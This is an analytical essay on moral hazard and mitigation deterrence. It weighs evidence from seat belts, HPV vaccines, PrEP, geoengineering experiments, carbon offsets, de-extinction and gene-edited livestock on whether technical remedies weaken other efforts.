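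The term entered climate policy through an insurance metaphor. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. According to Wagner and Zizzamia's *Green Moral Hazards* (2021), early writers, including the physicist David Keith (2000), presented the sunlight method as insurance against climate catastrophe, and moral hazard became a natural name for one of its dangers. By 2009 the Royal Society was calling moral hazard one of the main ethical objections to geoengineering.

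### A remedy without an insurer

In economics, moral hazard involves an insurer and a customer whose behaviour changes in a way the insurer cannot detect. Technologies often involve no insurer. Wagner and Zizzamia give the example of condoms, where the same person decides both to use one and to take more sexual risks, and they call this risk compensation. The case looks more like insurance when a government supplies or advertises the remedy, because one party then protects another.

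The conduct is often not hidden either. A fire insurer can't watch how a customer uses candles, but anyone can see that a country has stopped closing its coal plants. Governments do sometimes conceal what they are doing. Scott (2018), in *Ethics of Climate Engineering*, cites press reports from 2015 that China had understated its coal use by 15%. But outside monitors caught the discrepancy, and the harder problem was that nobody could do much about it. An insurer can raise a customer's premium or cancel the policy, but no one has that kind of power over a large country.

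The people who relax their precautions may also not be the people who are harmed. When a policyholder is careless, the other members of the pool pay, but they chose to join it. The infusion patient who eats more bacon mostly puts his own arteries at risk. If rich countries put off cutting emissions because they expect to remove the carbon later, and the removal fails, the worst harm falls on poor communities and later generations, who never agreed to the risk. Scott takes this argument from the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters. He concludes that moral hazard is an ethical objection only when joined to a claim about justice.

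There are reasons to expect both more and less carelessness with technologies than with insurance. Baker points out that the economists' model assumes money fully makes up for a loss, which is plainly false of injuries. A worker with excellent insurance still doesn't want to lose a hand. A technology that prevents the injury removes that reason for care as well, so people may relax more. On the other hand, Baker found better evidence that insurance changes what people do after a loss, such as seeing a doctor more often, than that it makes them careless beforehand, which is what critics of new technologies mostly predict.

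### What the critic has to show

A critic who wants to reject a remedy on these grounds has to establish four things.

For a moral-hazard argument to succeed, the remedy must be partial, so that the risky behaviour still does some harm. If filters removed everything harmful from a factory's smoke, burning more fuel would do no damage through the smoke. The remedy must also cause people to cut their other efforts. A decline that would have happened anyway doesn't count. The cut must do more harm than the remedy prevents. Finally, rejecting the remedy gives up all the good it would have done, so the argument fails if another policy could prevent the cut with a smaller loss. Health insurers, for example, made patients pay part of the bill, which was a much smaller loss than abolishing health insurance would have been.

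Many moral-hazard arguments show, or just assert, only that people will become less careful. A little arithmetic shows that an argument needs much more than this to succeed.

### How much carelessness cancels a remedy?

Call the amount of risky behaviour 1, and let each unit do harm h. A remedy removes a share e of the harm per unit, and the behaviour then grows by a share b. Total harm changes from h to (1 + b)(1 − e)h, which is an increase only if

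b > e/(1 − e).

If the infusion halves the heart disease caused by each fatty meal, e is 0.5 and the threshold is 1, so patients would have to more than double their fatty meals to do themselves more harm than they did without it. If a remedy removes only a tenth of the harm, an increase of about 11% in the risky behavior cancels the benefit.

But fatty meals also do harm that the infusion does not touch, for instance by making people overweight and so more likely to develop diabetes. Let s be this side harm per unit. Total harm was h + s and becomes (1 + b)((1 − e)h + s), so the threshold falls to

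b > eh/((1 − e)h + s).

With e = 0.5, h = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, so a 50% increase in fatty meals would cancel the benefit.

| Share of the main harm removed | Growth in behaviour that cancels the gain, no side harm | The same, with a side harm half as large as the main harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 25% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 400% | 114% |
| 100% | No growth is enough | 200% |

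The bottom row shows that even a perfect remedy can backfire if the same behaviour also does harm that the remedy doesn't prevent. Solar geoengineering could backfire in this way, because it would cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, where it would keep acidifying the oceans.

The growth b has to be measured against what people would have done without the remedy, which may differ from what they do now. Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year, plans to cut this to 20, and then gets a remedy that halves the harm of each unit. If harm is proportional to emissions, which is a simplification, emitting 40 units with the remedy does as much harm as emitting 20 without it. The country would therefore lose the whole benefit of the remedy by giving up a quarter of its planned cut of 80. But if it would never have got below 90 without the remedy, it could abandon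 the cut entirely and still suffer only the harm of 50 units. So the objection is strongest when the remedy displaces a policy that would have succeeded, and weak when the policy was failing. Lin (2013) noted that commentators were increasingly dismissing the moral-hazard objection while emissions kept rising. This arithmetic gives them some reason to do so, though less wherever emissions cuts were going well.

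People may also relax because of a remedy that never arrives. In 2018 the company Carbon Engineering estimated that it could capture carbon dioxide from the air for $94 to $232 a tonne, when an earlier study had put the cost at about $1,000. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira said that, if the figures were right, the world might be able to stabilise the climate affordably without changing everyone's behaviour. But Scott reports that the company was working on synthetic fuel and had no buyers for carbon storage. If a remedy has only a probability p of working, and people relax whether it works or not, expected harm rises once b exceeds pe/(1 − pe). With e at 0.5, that threshold is 100% if the remedy is certain to work and 33% if it has an even chance. If the remedy is certain to fail, any relaxation increases harm.

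These formulas all measure only harm, but the extra behaviour may be worth it. The infusion patient could have stuck to his old diet and kept the whole reduction in risk. If he knows the dangers and eats more bacon anyway, he presumably prefers the bacon, and he may be better off even if his risk of heart disease ends up higher than before. This defence works for people who understand the risk and bear it themselves. It doesn't excuse a driver who speeds because of his seat belt and hits a pedestrian, and it does little to justify extra emissions.

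### Hale and the missing moral premise

In *Moral Hazards*, the philosopher Benjamin Hale (2005) rejects the claims that people who take more risks once they are insured are lying, cheating or stealing. In his view, the change in behaviour is not wrong in itself, so anyone who condemns it needs a separate argument.

In *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, Hale (2010) sorts moral-hazard objections to geoengineering into 15 arguments and looks for the missing premise in each. Critics who say that geoengineering lets countries free-ride on others have to show that each country owes a fair share of the effort. Others say that it encourages hubris, but people could say the same of almost any intervention in nature. Some complain that polluters will escape responsibility. Hale answers that a remedy that removes the harm also removes the wrong, unless the critic can show that the wrong lies in something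 other than the harm. Another complaint is that emissions will continue as before. He replies that continuing as before is not taking more risk, and that allowing people to continue is the purpose of the technology.

Hale is right that critics often leave out the moral premise, perhaps because they assume everyone shares it. Someone who thinks a cholesterol infusion rewards laziness has to explain why laziness matters if the patient stays healthy. Hale accepts that such explanations may be possible. He says he would still care how much fuel factories burned even if they had perfect filters, though for reasons other than risk, harm or cost.

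Hale's objections are less effective against an argument about consequences. Geoengineering removes the harm, and with it the wrong, only if it is a complete remedy, and hardly anyone thinks it is. If a partial remedy leads to more total harm, the critic need only assume that it is wrong to leave other people worse off, which few of geoengineering's supporters would deny. Hale objects that the version of the argument that compares possible futures depends on contingent facts, but so does every forecast. His point about carrying on as before depends on the baseline. A smoker who was about to quit, and doesn't because he has heard of a new lung treatment, smokes no more than last year but is at greater risk than if he had quit.

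### Deterrence and policy packages

The idea of mitigation deterrence includes that baseline. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield proposed it in 2018 for the climate debate, where mitigation means cutting emissions. They ask whether considering or promoting a technology might "for any reason deter or delay desirable levels of mitigation". They argue that this can happen through individual behaviour, the way a culture frames its options, or entrenched economic and political interests. An oil company that cites future carbon removal when it lobbies against a carbon tax could delay mitigation without making anyone feel safer, so a test of individual psychology would not detect the effect.

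The weak point of the definition is the word "desirable". If a new remedy is safe and cheap, people may be right to do less mitigation. The critic has to say how much mitigation is desirable once the remedy exists, and the two sides disagree mostly about that.

Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, consider mitigation deterrence an improvement on the idea of moral hazard but think it still treats the problem as an insurer would. An insurer expects its customers to take less care and can only adjust the terms and price of the policy, whereas a government can change the conduct itself with taxes, subsidies or rules. They worry mainly about substitution by policymakers, who may promote an unproven technology instead of building a clean electricity grid. Policymakers don't have to choose between carbon removal and deep cuts in emissions, and holding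 warming to tolerable levels will almost certainly need both, so presenting the two as rivals is a mistake. Jebari and colleagues suggest that talk of moral hazard may itself deter mitigation by teaching people that carbon removal can replace emissions cuts.

They propose "risk-response feedback", which means comparing whole packages of policies by their total effect on the climate, including the effect on how people behave. Suppose a town builds a sea wall. Residents may feel safe and drive more, or the sight of the wall may remind them of climate change and make them drive less. Planners should estimate both effects, then look for other policies that would reduce the first. For carbon removal, one such policy, which McLaren and others suggested in 2019, is to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon. Under a single target of net zero, a government can plan to emit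 30 units and remove 30, and if the removal fails it has no plan for those 30. With separate targets, it cannot use a promise of future removal to excuse a smaller cut.

Jebari and colleagues are right that proof of deterrence doesn't settle whether to go ahead. They object to the last premise of the four-part argument above, which is that no cheaper policy would prevent the cut. In *The Hazard of Environmental Morality*, Wagner and Merk (2018) similarly argue that moral hazard is not a good argument against seat belts or health insurance.

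The best reply is that the people who would design the package are among those most likely to relax their efforts. A legislature may adopt carbon removal, which is popular and years away, and drop the carbon tax that was supposed to go with it. Money and political attention are limited, so one policy can crowd out another even if nobody thinks of them as substitutes. The relevant package is therefore the one a government will probably enact and keep, which may be very different from the ideal one. Jebari and colleagues could accept this, since their method already includes politics in the forecast. But the forecast may then show that a technology will do more harm than good in a particular country, in which case the moral-hazard argument succeeds there. Their suggestion that the argument itself deters mitigation is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

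### When a remedy makes people try harder

The effect can also be the opposite. Wagner and Zizzamia argue that telling people about solar geoengineering may increase their support for cutting emissions, which they call an inverse moral hazard. In the formula, b would be negative, and the change in behaviour would add to the benefit of the remedy. Wagner and Zizzamia suggest that this could happen because people decide the technology won't work, find the idea crazy or immoral, or conclude that the problem must be very bad if scientists are considering something so drastic. They therefore advise opponents of geoengineering to use the subject to draw attention to climate change instead of trying to keep it out of discussion.

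Surveys and experiments can test whether this happens, but a clear result might not last. Two of the three reasons depend on people rejecting the remedy. If engineers showed that it worked and the public got used to it, those reasons would weaken, perhaps at about the time governments began to use it. The alarm could fade too, as alarm usually does. An inverse effect found while a technology is still an unfamiliar proposal is good evidence about the effect of discussing or researching it, but weaker evidence about what people will do once they can buy it. Evidence that people relax when they first hear of a remedy calls for the same caution, because they may think differently once they know its limits.

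## Do people relax their efforts when a technical remedy appears?

Car safety is the oldest test of whether people relax when a technical remedy protects them. In the late 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled nearly all the benefit by driving more dangerously. His yearly figures suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more pedestrians were dying outside them, which fits his argument. His comparison between states did not show the same pattern, which was a reason to doubt his conclusion even then.

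Later researchers had better data, because states passed seat-belt laws at different times. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used this variation to find that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's safety agency had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. In 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the protection. Some drivers probably do take more risks when they have safety equipment, as Peltzman argued, but he probably overestimated the effect.

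### Vaccines and preventive drugs

The human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancers. When vaccines against it arrived, some parents feared that girls would take vaccination as permission for riskier sex. Monica Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in 2016, and none of them found riskier behaviour or more sexually transmitted infections after vaccination. In some of the studies vaccinated people were more careful than unvaccinated people, but this probably reflects the kind of family that gets its children vaccinated. In 2015, Anupam Jena and colleagues addressed that problem by comparing insurance records from before and after vaccination. Vaccinated girls had more such infections than unvaccinated girls in both periods, and the gap did not widen.

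This is good evidence about the HPV vaccine, but it may not apply to other remedies. Children usually get the vaccine at 11 or 12, and it prevents a cancer that would appear decades later. Few teenagers were avoiding sex because of cervical cancer, so the vaccine could do little to make them less cautious.

HIV is different, because fear of it was a main reason why many gay men used condoms. Many people who take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug taken to prevent HIV infection, do change their behaviour. In 2018 Michael Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of men who have sex with men. Most of the studies showed more sex without condoms after men started PrEP, and the odds of rectal chlamydia were 59% higher. Part of that rise may come from testing, since men on PrEP usually have a check-up every three months, which catches infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Surveys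 in Melbourne and Sydney by Martin Holt and colleagues found that the share of gay and bisexual men on PrEP rose from 2% in 2013 to 24% in 2017, while consistent condom use with casual partners fell from 46% to 31%.

HIV infections still fell. In the English PROUD trial, researchers assigned 544 men either to start PrEP immediately or to wait a year. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86% after adjusting for the time each man was in the trial. The men knew whether they were taking the drug, so the 86% already includes the effect of any carelessness. After New South Wales gave PrEP to 3,700 men at high risk, new HIV diagnoses among gay men in the state fell from 295 to 221 in a year. The extra chlamydia is a harm that lowers the formula's threshold for when carelessness cancels a remedy, but chlamydia is curable and HIV is not.

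### Reading about solar geoengineering

Nobody has used solar geoengineering, so researchers can only test how people respond to the idea of it. Most studies concern stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Typically, some participants read a short text about it and others read something else. The researchers then compare how much each group supports or contributes to cutting emissions.

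Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets, which are payments for someone else to reduce emissions. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kg of carbon dioxide. People who read only about climate change bought 4 offsets on average, and people who also read about aerosol injection bought 4.59. That difference was not statistically significant, but after adjusting for education, moral attitudes and other factors, Merk et al. estimated a significant increase of 0.77 offsets. Even people who thought the technology would work did not buy fewer offsets.

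The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence against a decrease. The researchers adjusted for some factors, such as a feeling of moral obligation, that they measured only after participants had read the texts and bought their offsets. Someone who has just spent €6 on offsets may report a stronger sense of obligation as a result, so the adjustment could create a difference or hide one. They also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for finishing too quickly.

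The clearest evidence that people relax their efforts comes from a study of how geoengineering is described. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) found that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions among Americans, both conservatives and others. The most optimistic description suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change. A more moderate version had no such effect. The effect of the optimistic description is unsurprising, but politicians and companies also write optimistically, so it may be closer to what people read in real life than a balanced text from a university.

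Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a stricter test with 2,284 Americans. They hid its purpose by mixing the climate text with passages on abortion and gene editing, and they let participants give money they had earned in the study to charity. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary emissions cuts and 14.8% of those who read nothing about the climate. Support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group, at 3.71 on a five-point scale against 3.80 and 3.81 in the other two, but chance could easily explain the difference.

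Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found no significant effect, and also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For donations, they ruled out a change of 5 percentage points or more. Only about 15% of people donated, so a 5-point change would equal a third of all donors. Their estimate and its margin of error make a fall of more than about 3 points unlikely, but a 3-point fall would still equal a fifth of donors. The study is therefore strong evidence against a collapse of effort and weaker evidence against a modest decline.

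In an April 2024 survey, 2,509 Americans read a balanced text about aerosol injection, a text about cutting emissions, both texts or neither. People who read both supported emissions policies slightly more than people who read neither, by 0.053 standard deviations (p = 0.099). That difference is too small to matter in practice, and if the texts had no effect, one at least as large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The text about aerosol injection made readers more likely to think that, without cuts now, the world might have to deploy unproven and harmful technologies, and less likely to think that technology could solve the problem without cuts. People who had not been worried about global warming seemed to become somewhat more supportive of climate policy, but the researchers could not show that they responded differently from everyone else.

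Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* reports the largest experiment, for which an American environmental organisation showed different advertisements to about 340,000 Facebook users in 2018 and 2019. The researchers counted how many people "liked" the organisation's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the first round, mentioning solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy made no significant difference to likes. Only an advertisement that called it an excuse by "Big Oil" had an effect, attracting more conservatives and fewer liberals than a similar one that didn't mention geoengineering.

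The newsletter results fit the title less well. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% after one that mentioned solar geoengineering, told people not to let it distract them and asked for the same help with cutting emissions. The drop is large, but the same message did not reduce likes among liberals, and it raised them among moderates. A longer and more confusing advertisement could also put people off signing up without making them complacent. Merk and Wagner are right to find no consistent effect, though "little effect" understates a fall of more than half.

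Studies of carbon removal have had different results with different methods. In 2017, four researchers found that learning about removal could weaken support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo point out that the same four found no such effect in 2022, when the comparison group also read about climate change.

### Games with a remedy that works

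Climate policy depends on what other people will do, but someone reading a text at home has no reason to think about that. Economists have therefore built games in which players can lose real money. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three. In each round, every player had 100 tokens and could invest some to protect the whole group from a coming loss. This investment represented cutting emissions. After five rounds, some groups also gained a free technology that reduced the loss. Players wanted different amounts of it, but the highest amount anyone chose applied to everyone.

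Over the last ten rounds, players with the technology invested 41 tokens on average and players without it invested 32.6. They likely invested more because they feared that one player would use too much of the technology. The player who wanted the most geoengineering usually got it, and groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. Investing more at the start reduced the need for geoengineering, and so the damage that one enthusiastic player could do. Part of the gap may instead come from an interruption that only the groups with the technology had, since players in such games often cooperate more after any interruption.

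*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) avoided this problem by making the technology available to some players from the start. The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group had 200 tokens in total. Each token a player contributed protected 1% of what everyone had left, so 100 tokens protected everything. If a group fell short, any member could deploy a technology that would either save all the remaining tokens or destroy them.

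| Technology available | Average contribution by the group | Groups that protected everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 tokens | 8% |
| 10% likely to work | 95 tokens | 39% |
| 30% likely to work | 92 tokens | 33% |
| 50% likely to work | 93 tokens | 36% |
| 90% likely to work | 65 tokens | 8% |

People worked harder to avoid needing a dangerous technology. They contributed less when the technology would probably work, although the drop was not significant in most of the statistical tests. But the groups that relaxed still came out ahead, because the remedy prevented more harm than relaxing caused. Without the technology, an average group contributed 78 tokens and kept about 78% of the other 122, or 95. With the technology that was 90% likely to work, it contributed 65 and could expect to keep 90% of the other 135, or about 121.

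The newest experiment, by Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, suggests that people do relax their efforts. The researchers varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option still tended to increase cooperation, but efforts to cut emissions fell significantly as the technology became more effective and less uncertain. Players who stood to gain most from geoengineering did less to cut emissions, while those it could hurt did more.

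PrEP and HPV vaccination are consistent with the idea that people relax when a remedy works well and removes a danger they were actively guarding against. Relaxing also does the least harm in that situation, provided the remedy prevents all the damage. Solar geoengineering would not, because the oceans would still acidify, which the published games leave out. A successful technology could therefore lead people to relax in harmful ways, even though experiments on a frightening technology have not shown this effect.

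People also overestimate how much others will relax their efforts. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), some players acted as policymakers and others as citizens. The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to contribute less and so did not use it, and this fear of moral hazard left everyone worse off.

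### Firms and governments

Almost all of this evidence comes from individuals who read a page of text or played a game for an hour. It could not show whether oil companies and governments will use geoengineering as an excuse, which is what its critics mostly fear. Merk et al. say their results do not bear on policymakers or interest groups. Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook study, says in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion usually "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

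Some politicians have certainly used a technical remedy as an excuse for not cutting emissions. Wagner's *Geoengineering* cites a 2008 article in which Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, promoted geoengineering as an alternative to emissions cuts while Congress was fighting over a climate bill. The bill failed, but many of its opponents had other reasons to oppose it, so the article is evidence that the argument has been made but not that it had any effect.

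Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker offer evidence against this effect in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an article they wrote for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. After the Royal Society's 2009 report, the British government heard a great deal about geoengineering and funded three research projects. The country's emissions fell by over 30% in the years that followed, and in 2019 it set a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done otherwise. The case is also a weak test, because the projects ended in 2014 and ministers never had a working technology to rely on.

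Their other case is fertilising the ocean with iron so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. More than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on the idea, and policymakers lost interest. This shows that research can end a false hope. But the policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon, so the case does not show that they put more effort into cutting emissions.

Carbon removal is a better place to look than solar geoengineering, because many official climate plans already depend heavily on removing carbon later in the century. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026), an article by critics of this reliance, cites estimates that mitigation deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5 °C past the 1.5 °C limit. These estimates describe what may happen if the removal fails or displaces emission cuts. Nobody has observed the displacement itself, because that would require knowing what targets governments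 would otherwise have set. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviews a literature in which researchers disagree about whether any delay is occurring, partly because they define delay differently.

Companies provide the most direct evidence, because many of them already buy offsets. Kim, Li and Wu (2026) studied what companies do when a rating agency marks down their environmental and social record for reasons outside their control. Those for which cutting their own emissions would be expensive used more offsets instead. This is the kind of substitution critics describe, but these firms would also be the least likely to cut emissions if offsets did not exist, so little effort may have been lost.

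A comparison of 89 multinational companies, described in Law in Action's *Another Laughingstock*, found no significant difference between the climate strategies of those that bought carbon credits and those that didn't. This doesn't settle whether credits discourage emission cuts, because a company that cares about the climate may both buy credits and cut its emissions, which would hide any such effect. Oeko-Institut's *Correlation or Causation?*, a review for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, therefore treats the reasons companies buy credits separately from the effects of buying them.

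A better test would use a sudden change in the remedy that the companies did not cause. In 2022 and 2023, journalists and researchers reported that many offsets were worthless, and buying them became embarrassing. If offsets had been replacing real emissions cuts, the companies that relied on them most should afterwards have cut emissions faster than similar companies that never used them. If they dropped their climate promises instead, the offsets had probably been replacing very little.

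Governments are harder to test because there are so few of them. Researchers could compare countries that set one net target with countries that set separate targets for cuts and removal, before and after each rule took effect. They could also read drafts of bills, lobbyists' letters and minutes of meetings to see whether a measure was already in the plan, who removed it, and whether those people mentioned the remedy before or only after they had decided. Or they could give half of a group of legislators or officials a briefing on a new technology, then ask the whole group to divide a real budget. This experiment would still measure a response to a short text, but from people who have the power to abandon a policy.

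## Does genetic engineering weaken the will to solve problems by other means?

Critics fear that, because of genetic engineering, officials will stop protecting wild habitats, farmers will go on crowding their animals, taxpayers will become less willing to support disabled people, and governments will neglect the poverty and pollution that make people ill. The evidence is best for the concern about habitats, because a government minister has openly presented a genetic technology as an alternative to regulation, and researchers have tested how the public reacts to the same idea.

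### Edited wolves and the endangered species list

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Dallas company that hopes to bring back the woolly mammoth, announced that it had revived the dire wolf, which died out about 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits in 14 genes of the grey wolf and produced pups by cloning. Lean, Latham and colleagues, in *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard*, find it implausible that so few edits could recreate a species. They point out that Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, told New Scientist in May 2025 that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits, but in June told the podcaster Joe Rogan, who has a much larger audience, that "they are dire wolves". Colossal announced two more births in December 2026 (Takahashi, 2026, *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more dire wolves*).

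Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, is responsible for enforcing much of the Endangered Species Act. Two days after the first announcement, he told his staff to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal", and suggested finding ways to get animals off the endangered list instead of raising money to get them on it. Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* reports these remarks. Critics of de-extinction had been predicting this kind of argument since 2013.

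But the wolves probably did not cause the policy change that followed. On the day of Colossal's announcement, the Interior Department sent the White House a proposal to weaken the Act's ban on harming protected animals, according to Salon (2025), so officials must have started drafting it earlier. For decades the government had counted some destruction of habitat as harm. The final rule of July 2026 allows drilling, mining and logging in that habitat as long as nobody kills or injures the animals themselves, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026).

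The Department of the Interior (2026) justified the rule by citing property rights and a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how agencies must read statutes, and did not mention de-extinction. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the legal reasoning comes from Justice Scalia's dissent in an earlier case about the same definition. Republicans had also loosened the Act during Donald Trump's first term, before Colossal was launched. Burgum did know the company well by 2025. A state fund invested $3 million in it while he was governor of North Dakota, and its representatives met him in March 2025. Still, his party had long wanted this change and would very likely have made it even if the wolves had never been born.

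Colossal says it wants to add to conservation, and it has put money into doing so. In June the Department of the Interior (2026) announced an agreement under which the company and the US Fish and Wildlife Service will store living cells from threatened species. Colossal hopes to cover every species protected under the Act and expects to spend tens of millions of dollars (Zimmer and Einhorn, 2026). Scientists at San Diego's Frozen Zoo have used frozen cells to clone black-footed ferrets, widening the gene pool of a species that nearly disappeared. But federal biologists will usually collect the samples, and Burgum has cut the Service's staff heavily, so the project could take time from work in the field. An animal made from a frozen cell also needs somewhere to live. Chris Servheen, a grizzly bear biologist, thought Burgum's remarks showed that he had misunderstood the purpose of the Act,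 according to Mountain Journal's *As Interior Secretary Doug Burgum Touts Revival of Dire Wolf*.

### What people accept when a company promises to recreate a species

Lean and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on whether the promise of de-extinction makes extinction more acceptable. They recruited 375 Americans online and kept 363 after attention checks. Each participant read about one building project that would wipe out a species. The project was either a port and highway in Mississippi that would destroy the last breeding ponds of the dusky gopher frog, or a desalination plant for an AI server centre that would take the last habitat of the salt marsh harvest mouse. Half read that the developers would make up for the loss by paying to conserve other species. The other half read that the developers would store the animal's DNA, put it into a close relative, and release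 the new version elsewhere.

Participants then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the percentage who agreed, meaning they chose 5 or more.

| Statement | Frog: other species conserved | Frog: species recreated | Mouse: other species conserved | Mouse: species recreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good of the project outweighs this extinction | 36.2% | 36.9% | 28.5% | 37.0% |
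| The compensation makes the company less blameworthy | 37.3% | 33.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Causing an extinction is justified if this compensation follows | 27.5% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 28.3% |
| If the compensation works, more such projects are acceptable | 28.6% | 19.5% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

Lean and colleagues found no significant effect of the promise on any of these answers, but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. Across both stories, people promised de-extinction scored about 0.2 points higher on whether the project was worth the extinction. Given the sample size and the spread of answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points lower to about half a point higher. In the mouse story, all four answers moved in the direction critics predict, but this may well be chance, since the same did not happen in the frog story.

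The choice of comparison group matters more. Everyone in the study was offered some compensation, so the results show only that offering de-extinction made people no more willing to accept an extinction than offering to pay for the conservation of other species did. If both offers made people more willing, the study could not detect it. A third group, told that the company would do nothing to make up for the loss, would have shown whether this happened.

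However, 51.9% of participants who thought scientists could recreate the species said that causing its extinction would be justified, compared with 16.7% of those who doubted it or were unsure. Perhaps people who believe in de-extinction reason that the loss is temporary, or perhaps people who already cared little about the frog found it convenient to believe that someone could bring it back. The second explanation fits better with the absence of any overall rise, but the first would matter more as belief in the technology spread. NASW's *De-extinction narratives can change attitudes on conservation* reports that the researcher Schnebly examined 52 web articles about de-extinction and found that most of them encouraged the idea that extinction is reversible.

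Burgum's argument and the survey result can both be true because they concern different people. The survey estimated an average among ordinary Americans, about three quarters of whom said the extinction would be bad. Burgum already thought the Endangered Species Act was broken. Someone who wants to open a habitat to drilling can cite de-extinction even if it has not changed his mind or reduced his efforts to protect species. Lean and colleagues suggest that this may describe Burgum. His argument would do damage only if it persuaded people who would otherwise have objected, such as a few undecided members of Congress, and a survey of the general public is a poor way to detect that.

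### Pigs that resist a virus, and cows without horns

Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS) is a viral disease that makes sows lose their litters and gives pigs pneumonia. The virus enters a pig's cells by attaching to a protein made by the gene CD163. Breeders can delete the part of the gene that the virus uses, and a pig that inherits the deletion from both parents is resistant. American regulators approved the edit in April 2025, according to the FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary NADA 141-609*. Scientists in Scotland who raised such pigs saw no harm to their health, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Engineering PRRS resistant pigs*. The breeding company PIC did not plan to sell the pigs in the United States before 2026. In May 2025 its parent firm was still seeking clearance in Mexico, Canada and Japan, all major buyers of American pork, according to ISAAA's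 *Gene-Edited PRRS-Resistant Pigs Get US FDA Approval* (2025).

Here the worry is that gene-edited livestock would lead farmers and meat companies to do less to improve farms. An organic pig farmer told the BBC in 2018 that such an edit becomes "a problem rather than a solution" if companies don't change how they keep their pigs. The philosopher Devolder (2021), in *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection*, finds three separate concerns behind such complaints.

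The simplest objection is that editing treats a symptom and not its cause. Devolder accepts this but gives it little weight. Cholesterol drugs do nothing about diet or lack of exercise, and few people object to them. An edit that protects pigs from a virus is acceptable for the same reason, as long as nobody claims it does more.

Another concern is that editing pigs to resist PRRS would leave the cause of the disease, crowding, in place, because farmers would lose a reason to give the pigs more space. Devolder doubts that PRRS gives farmers much reason now, since they already crowd pigs that have no resistance to it. She adds that edited pigs could still catch other infections. She also questions whether crowding is really the cause. The virus may travel on the wind, so pigs with more room would probably still catch it, though it would spread more slowly. More space would benefit pigs in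 other ways, but it would also take land from crops unless people ate less pork.

Hornless dairy cattle are a harder case for Devolder. Farmers remove cows' horns, which is painful for the animals, because horned cows in confined barns injure each other and their handlers. Gene editing can produce cows that never grow horns, and later generations inherit the trait through ordinary breeding. Many farmers hate dehorning, which gives them a reason to look for a different kind of barn, and gene editing would remove that reason. Devolder thinks the effect would probably be small, because farmers' dislike of dehorning has not led many of them to change their barns so far.

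The concern she takes most seriously is that edits like these prolong factory farming. She assumes that ending it would be best, and grants that editing might delay the end by making the system cheaper to run. But she denies that a delay would be enough to make editing wrong. She argues that it was right to improve the lives of enslaved people in the American South, even though doing so may have postponed abolition.

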